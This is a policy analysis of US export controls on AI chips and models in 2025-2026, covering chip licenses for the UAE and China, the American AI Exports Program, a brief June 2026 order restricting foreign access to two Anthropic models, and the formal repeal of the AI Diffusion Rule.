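Later that month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's license covered about 12 percent of the chips it was supposed to receive by the end of 2027.

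The new license was also close to what the Biden administration had planned for a vetted foreign company. As a national validated end user, G42 could have had 100,000 H100s in the UAE at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the middle of 2026, and the license allowed the equivalent of 133,000. The old rule would probably also have required an agreement between the two governments, as the new policy did. So ending the Diffusion Rule at first changed the paperwork for the largest local company in the Gulf more than it changed the number of chips the company could get.

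### License-free chips for named companies

BIS went much further for the UAE on 10 July 2026. It moved the country out of the groups for chemical and biological weapons concerns (D:3) and missile concerns (D:4) and into A:5, a group of close partners. BIS does not normally enforce the license requirement for advanced chips in A:5 countries. It kept enforcing the requirement in the UAE, however, and exempted only certain recipients:

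- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and Core42, a related cloud company, until 6 April 2027.

BIS set no limit on how many chips the companies could import. The American companies can also use a license exception to bring in other controlled goods for their data centers, such as thermal cameras for security. G42 and Core42 received an exemption for advanced computing items only.

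The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. BIS has applied the Diffusion Rule's preference for companies headquartered in certain countries to individual firms. If security were the only concern, G42, one of the two companies, would only have to show that its data centers were safe.

Any other company in the UAE, including an American one, can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in ordinary export licensing, have no stated role in this decision.

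BIS gave several reasons for treating the UAE so well. The country had improved its export controls, and an American export control officer worked there with local authorities, which are both reasons to expect less smuggling. BIS also pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and to the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE had become more important to Washington's strategy toward Iran.

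If officials gave real weight to help in a war, which does not make chips harder to steal, they were bargaining over much more than AI safeguards. This is the broad form of the bargaining reading, and the matching investments also support it.

Private interest is another possible explanation. BIS wrote that it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The payment does not prove that anyone traded chips for money, and MGX would obviously benefit from any deal with Abu Dhabi. But it gives outsiders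 one more reason to doubt that the UAE's terms reflect only American AI policy.

BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, but Humain still needed licenses after July 2026. Either the UAE's record on export controls or its role in the war could explain the difference.

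### The H20 and a share of the revenue

The administration began by tightening restrictions on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a license to sell its H20 chip there. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 2,370, or 15 percent of an H100's. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which matters for inference because a chip producing an answer spends much of its time moving weights out of memory.

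The administration changed course in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from those sales. He said he had first asked for 20 percent.

A chip is equally useful to the Chinese military whether or not the US Treasury gets a share of the price. The payment is therefore hard to explain by security concerns, unless officials had already decided that the H20 was harmless. Lutnick gave a different reason in a television interview that July, when he said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The remark gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips, so he had little to gain by making it. It is therefore fairly good evidence that officials wanted other countries, even China, to depend on American technology.

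Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The conditions for selling H200s to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and about the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS carried out his decision with a rule in January. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the rule as a way to strengthen national security. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as other influences.

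The Bureau of Industry and Security moved these chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter met a list of conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
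- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory with American headquarters tests a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm what the chips can do.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and secures the site. The exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

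Unlike a country quota, the limit of one-half sets no fixed maximum. Under this policy, China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as the United States, so each further American purchase raises the limit. If Nvidia ships a million H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, would have a limit of zero.

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep a destination's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. Together with the rules on orders and factory capacity, the limit protects the American lead and gives American buyers first claim on scarce chips. Anthropic had defended the Diffusion Rule partly by arguing that chips sent abroad are unavailable to American data centers. Trump's officials accepted a version of that argument even as they opened sales to China, the main country the Diffusion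 Rule was meant to exclude.

The testing requirement also helped the government raise money. The new policy covered only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan had to enter the country before going to China. According to Reuters, the government charged a 25 percent tariff when such chips arrived. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made the earlier 15 percent payment legally doubtful. An import tariff raises money from the same sale without formally being an export tax.

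BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Tencent could therefore get H200s for a site in Shenzhen on terms it could not get for one in Malaysia. This makes sense if officials wanted to be able to inspect and charge for every sale, but it is odd if the aim is to keep computing power out of China.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

BIS does not normally publish its licensing decisions. The best figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which released records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent. The rest could include applications still awaiting a decision.

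Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists buyers including Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Mast, a Republican, published the records of a Republican administration, so party rivalry doesn't explain the disclosure.

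If the chips approved for Tencent were H200s, they alone came to about three times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland license in three years. The comparison shows how far the policy had moved, although Poland no longer had a quota by then.

Chips approved for export have not necessarily been shipped. The committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still spoke of "minimal exports" and "very few" chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. By then the US government had also approved sales to a unit of the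 telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

By then, the Chinese government was imposing most of the limits on H200 imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first H200s but had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside mainland China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips, especially for inference.

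In the next table, each chip counts as one H100 equivalent. This is about right for the H200 but too high for any weaker chips that were approved.

| Stage | Chips for China | Number of quotas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 68 |
| BIS approved in the same months | 879,000 | 18 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 12 |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 96,000 | 2 |

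The last row is an estimate. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China that quarter, and the table assumes a price of $25,000 per chip. Those sales were only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with these sales. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may still have owned many of the chips, since a company does not record a sale until the buyer takes control of the goods. The figure also comes from two anonymous sources and may be too high.

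Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of this kind to China, but gave no reason. Low demand is an unlikely explanation. AsiaOne reported that the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year on the mainland, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia fills those orders, far more of its hardware will reach China through them than through the H200 licenses.

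Deliveries therefore understate how many chips the US government was willing to let China buy. The 879,000 chips it approved are a better measure of American intentions, because the much smaller number in Chinese data centers mainly reflects the Chinese government's decisions.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to promote complete packages of American AI to countries the administration wanted to win over. The Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The program's stated aims were to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

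A group of companies applies together and must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. Chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or government administration.

The group must include the company that supplies the most by value in each layer. An American company must lead the group, and a foreign company's American subsidiary does not qualify. No member, subcontractor or local partner can come from a "country of concern", a legal category of adversary states.

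For hardware, Commerce looks for at least 51 percent American content, measured by the value of manufacturing done in the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, so a package built around them could fall short. Commerce can make exceptions, but the test suggests that it wanted the program to support American factories as well as spread American designs.

For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds its intellectual property. An open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American company handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. Commerce excludes open-weight models from countries of concern, even though anyone can download them without paying the developer. The exclusion makes little sense as protection against theft, but it is consistent with an effort to compete over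 whose models the world builds on.

The program gives foreign companies one way to play a leading role. In exceptional cases, Commerce can name a foreign supplier of hardware or models a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for the supplier's own country. A Polish developer's model could be at the center of a package for Poland, but not one for the Czech Republic. The US government would thus help the developer serve its home market while leaving the export market to Americans.

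This is still more than the Diffusion Rule offered the same company. Under that rule, Commerce would probably have refused it a license to share the weights of a large closed model trained on American chips, even with a neighboring firm. The export program's ownership test also applies to models, not data centers. Applicants must explain who will build, own and operate each package, but Commerce does not require the data center's owner to be American, so a foreign government could own the machines and run American models on them.

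Washington committed itself to little in return. Commerce puts a chosen package on a list that American officials promote abroad, and may give it priority in licensing and referrals for financing. It does not guarantee a license or a loan. A group can apply without naming a foreign buyer, so a designation does not mean that any export will follow.

Applications closed on 30 June 2026. Commerce gave itself 14 business days to check that each was complete, then 60 days to decide, so it aimed to finish by about 19 September. Even then, a chosen group would have to find a customer, and a Saudi customer would still need a license for the chips. The program does not reserve packages for poor countries or automatically subsidize them, although applicants can ask for government loans and other support. Commerce asks applicants to show demand and foreign competition, and it expected the strongest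 cases to be in markets where a buyer was choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. That would favor a rich country with several Chinese offers over a poor country with none.

### Reading aims from deals

The Diffusion Rule made American intentions fairly easy to infer because it treated similar countries, such as Spain and Portugal, differently in a single document. The later deals allow few comparisons like this. The UAE differs from Saudi Arabia in its export controls, its investments, its role in the war and its dealings with the president's family, and any of these differences could explain why it received better terms.

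A deal also reflects what the other side would accept. US officials may have wanted American companies to own all the chips in Abu Dhabi and settled for four-fifths, or they may have offered G42 nothing at first. The terms became known through press reports on a draft, so it is hard to tell which ones Washington wanted and which it conceded. Someone who looked only at deliveries to China would conclude that Washington had barely loosened its export controls.

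The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Officials hurrying to carry out a presidential promise may not have weighed each buyer, so the approval of 43,000 chips for Baidu is even weaker evidence of what they thought of Baidu.

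However, these decisions had political consequences that the Biden administration never faced over the Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list and drew public criticism from a Republican committee chairman. They would have had little reason to do this if they regarded H200s in China as an intolerable danger. Their willingness to sell was genuine, though the reason for it is unclear.

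Terms that recur in unrelated deals are the best evidence of American intentions, because no single bargaining partner can account for them. The Emirati agreement and the China rule both tied foreign computing power to an equal or larger American amount. American companies got most of the UAE's chips and had to lead every package in the export program. The Diffusion Rule had pursued the same preferences through percentages and tiers, so both administrations wanted a large American share even though they disagreed about quotas.

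They also both kept the power to reverse their decisions. BIS could have revoked a validated user's status under the old rule, and it can now refuse a new license or let an exemption lapse. The old limits at least followed a published schedule through the end of 2027. G42 may import as many chips as it can buy, but only until 6 April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or BIS extends that permission.

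## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two models

While the Commerce Department was inviting companies to sell packages of American AI abroad, it cut foreigners off from two of the best American models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a license to let any foreign person use them. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted the use of models over the internet, and officials of both administrations had promised that foreigners could use American AI while the United States kept control of it.

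### Two new models and an executive order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use its models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, according to Anthropic, a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

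A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing such models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it.

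The R Street Institute's *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* objects that the order "never defines" trusted partners. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that Trump also disclaimed any authority to require licenses for developing or distributing models. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary imposed a license requirement on two models. The two decisions do not conflict legally, because Commerce relied on export law. But Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, which led HSF Kramer (2026) to question how voluntary the reviews were.

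### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In it, he required a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary.

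In export law, a foreign person is either an individual who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or an organization incorporated outside the United States. The requirement therefore applied, for example, to a Canadian working for Anthropic in California on a temporary visa. BIS had been more lenient in the Diffusion Rule, which exempted the permanent foreign employees of first-tier companies from its license requirement, even for model weights.

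*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) warns that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading companies were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, a ban on even some of them could have kept Anthropic from using the engineers it needed to fix the problem.

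The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available around the world.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's reasons became public mainly through David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a last resort.

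The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon stood to lose money if the model went offline, so its concern was probably sincere, though that does not show how serious the problem was.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result.

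If Anthropic was right, the ban kept very little from foreign hackers. The company had a strong interest in this conclusion, since it had filed confidentially to go public weeks earlier. It had also said that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak, and officials may have been more worried about that than about the one at issue. But Anthropic wrote that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

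Another possible explanation is a feud between the government and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, had labeled the company a "supply chain risk," and the two were in court over the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

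### The legal basis and its critics

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

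Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations allow BIS to require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

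The second ground covers named countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that he also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on this basis.

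Officials could answer that if Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a ban on Russians alone will not keep out a Russian agent who opens an account in Canada. BIS used similar reasoning in 2025 to justify requiring licenses for chips worldwide. The argument works for anonymous users of Fable, but it is weak for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen that model's users individually.

Critics also doubted that using a model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user receives no source code or underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending in June, and it suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power.

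Commerce might argue that access still passes on some of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't apply the same reasoning to ordinary software. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving that person the version a computer runs does not, even though an expert can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

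Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. On this theory, though, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the developer's safeguards cannot reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

BIS could not easily have used the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights instead, because it had stopped enforcing the rule a year earlier and the classification did not cover use over the internet.

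On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence behind the order and his criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether he had followed the notice and consultation process that Congress requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

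### The second letter and the end of the order

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, the deadline the House members had set for a reply. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could have Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

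The approved organizations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, which makes some sense because only a few vetted organizations could use it, while Fable 5 was for anyone.

Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained new safeguards against the technique Amazon had reported. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research.

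Foreign organizations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 1 July Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, although it no longer needed a license. It had previously planned to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the power to restrict access again.

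The government also influenced access to OpenAI's models, without a formal order. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, after giving officials their names. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step. This counts against the idea that officials acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, though they made a request of OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

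In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary review framework Trump had ordered, but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). A Polish bank therefore cannot look up what would make it a trusted partner. If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, it would probably have refused the bank a copy of a leading closed-weight model, but the bank could have read the terms in advance.

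### Allied reactions

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that measures against serious risks should not discriminate against trusted partners, and added, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

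The order overshadowed the summit of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies in Evian, France, the following week. Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of leading models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He said he had pleaded forcefully for continued access. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut customers off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

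Macron also looked for a way around the ban. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks among leaders and technology executives about supplying the best models through trusted partners. The Europeans wanted exceptions for themselves more than open access for everyone. Macron agreed that democracies should keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments.

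Criticism in France and the Netherlands came from across the political spectrum. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, alongside Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties. All three called for Europe to control more of its own AI.

Yet in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. They were angry about the order but evidently did not think they could do without the United States. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, made the milder request that trusted partners take part in setting controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". BIS eased chip exports to the UAE about a week later.

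Graylin and Rosenwasser treat releases by two competitors as responses to the order. They report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers could run it without regard to borders. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may have been a response to the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

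The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, titled its analysis of the episode *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite it, warn that China could restrict its companies' future models too, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Their warning is for countries that see Chinese open-weight models as insurance.

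### The comparison with satellite navigation

The United States has previously restricted a technology the world depends on. Until May 2000, the Pentagon made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. It added small errors to the clock times and positions that the satellites broadcast, and authorized military receivers could remove them. The military service was accurate to about 16 meters and the civilian service to about 101 meters.

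Even after the restriction ended, Washington could still deny the GPS signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasize that Europe, China and Russia responded by spending tens of billions of dollars between them on Galileo, BeiDou and a revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski expect American promises about AI to be even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

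Porteous and Kaplan (2026) argue in *GPS and the Limits of Control* that Washington gave up the restriction partly because it had stopped working. A receiver at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The Transportation Department awarded a $475 million contract for a correction system while the Pentagon was still adding the errors. The restriction was also expensive for American companies. A 1994 study estimated that the GPS market would be worth $42 billion over the next decade with the restriction and $64 billion without it.

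Meanwhile, the military had learned to jam GPS in a particular area, so it could deny the signal to an enemy without making it worse for everybody else. Porteous and Kaplan suggest a similar approach for AI, in which providers would check customers' identities, refuse service to known bad actors and monitor how people use the models. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly in June, so even a ban limited to a few hostile countries would have been hard to carry out.

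The comparison with GPS has limits, as they acknowledge. One government built and ran GPS, but more than a dozen developers around the world have AI models not far behind the best. GPS also stayed largely the same for over a decade, while AI models improve almost every month. A ship's captain with a degraded signal still knew roughly where the ship was, whereas Fable's users lost access completely and had to switch to other models.

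The history of GPS shows that a government can restrict a technology for years and later share it fully. It also shows why allied reactions are a poor guide to American intentions. Europe built Galileo because the United States could cut off the GPS signal, whether or not it intended to.

### Weighing the order as evidence

In the first letter, Lutnick made no exception for any ally. He could have exempted Britain and Canada in a sentence, since the export regulations already list close partners. If officials were firmly committed to sharing the best models with allies, they did not act on that commitment that Friday.

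But the letter may reflect the legal tools available more than attitudes toward foreigners. By Sacks's account, the administration first wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model for everyone. Export law, which concerns foreigners, gave it a quick way to force Anthropic to act. An American criminal could have misused Fable as easily as a Canadian one, so nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones.

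The second letter is better evidence, because officials had two weeks to think and had heard the allies' complaints at the G7. They could have put any organization on the list and reportedly chose only American ones. A French employee of an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a French company could not. As with the headquarters test for chips, the employer's nationality mattered more than the employee's. But officials may have started with the organizations they knew best, and they lifted all the restrictions four days later.

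The order fits the security reading better than the others. The concentration reading, that the US wants to keep the development of leading models at home, predicts that foreigners would be free to use them, because a customer who only asks questions stays dependent on the developer. The commerce reading, that the US wants to sell American products, predicts that officials would promote foreign use. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points to the order's conflict with the American AI Exports Program, which was supposed to supply allies with American models. Applications for that program closed on the day Commerce withdrew the order.

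The order may have been a bargaining tactic, but the known concessions came from Anthropic, and no foreign government is known to have offered anything in return for access. Security does not fully explain the order either, because officials were not ranking countries consistently by trust. In a note attached to the ChinaTalk episode *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the outlet SAIL Media quoted the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while the chips that make them were free to go to China. "Free" is an exaggeration, since BIS required licenses and testing for H200s, but it had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies in the preceding six months.

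Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Washington has shown both the legal power and the political will to decide which countries may use leading models. The legal power is less certain than they suggest, because there are doubts about whether access to a model is an export. Officials did show the will, but only for 18 days, during an alarm about one model. A permanent restriction would be much stronger evidence that the United States means to keep its best models from its allies. The order does show that officials were willing to interrupt foreigners' use of American AI, which both administrations had presented as what they were happiest to share.

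## The formal repeal and the rule that replaced it in November 2026

When Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule and replace it, but did not repeal it until 19 November 2026. On the same day, BIS introduced new controls that come closest to the replacement it had promised.

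### A rule on the books but unenforced

An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, but in May 2025 BIS issued only a press release, and Commerce told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. A Polish company that ordered 60,000 H100s that summer faced no practical obstacle, but its supplier still legally needed a license.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and BIS had not sent Congress anything. Once Congress receives a rule, it can cancel it by a joint resolution, which also bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form.

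GAO answered on 12 May 2026 and, as Pillsbury explains, treated the plan to repeal the rule separately from the decision to stop enforcing it. GAO found the plan too preliminary to review because BIS had not started the formal procedure. It found that the decision not to enforce did count as a rule, since it suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company from then on. Commerce had said its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO took as confirmation that the decision was more than an internal matter.

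Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The government has five years to act on export violations, so a later administration could in theory have pursued shipments from this period. Companies could have argued that they relied on the press release. General Prohibition 10 also forbids people to resell or service goods they know were exported illegally, so the uncertainty could have extended to a chip's later owners.

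The delay could mean that officials wanted to keep a worldwide license requirement available for bargaining, or that they had not agreed on a replacement. Morrison Foerster describes the replacement's contours as not fully established. The legal record does not favor either explanation.

### Companies with Chinese parents

Under the headquarters test of November 2023, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule reorganized the regulations and moved this requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters wondered whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan obtained advanced chips in this period, sometimes on the assumption that no license was needed.

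On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, alleging that no restrictions remained on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance confirming that the license requirement still applied, and maintained that it had enforced it continuously since 2023. Bloomberg then reported that Trump administration officials privately disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

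The written record partly supports BIS. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) set a presumption of denial for companies with Chinese parents, including those located outside China. An exporter who read the rule could hardly have thought BIS was indifferent to such sales. But exporters were unsure who had to apply, and the rule's standard for judging applications did not settle that.

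GAO's finding implies that any gap was in enforcement, not in the law, because the Diffusion Rule required a license for these chips everywhere. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about 12 and a half months after the May 2025 announcement.

If Chinese subsidiaries did buy Blackwell chips without licenses, that is weak evidence of what officials wanted. Officials had dropped a complicated rule without checking what else depended on it, and they restated the restriction two days after the problem became public.

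### What BIS repealed and what it kept

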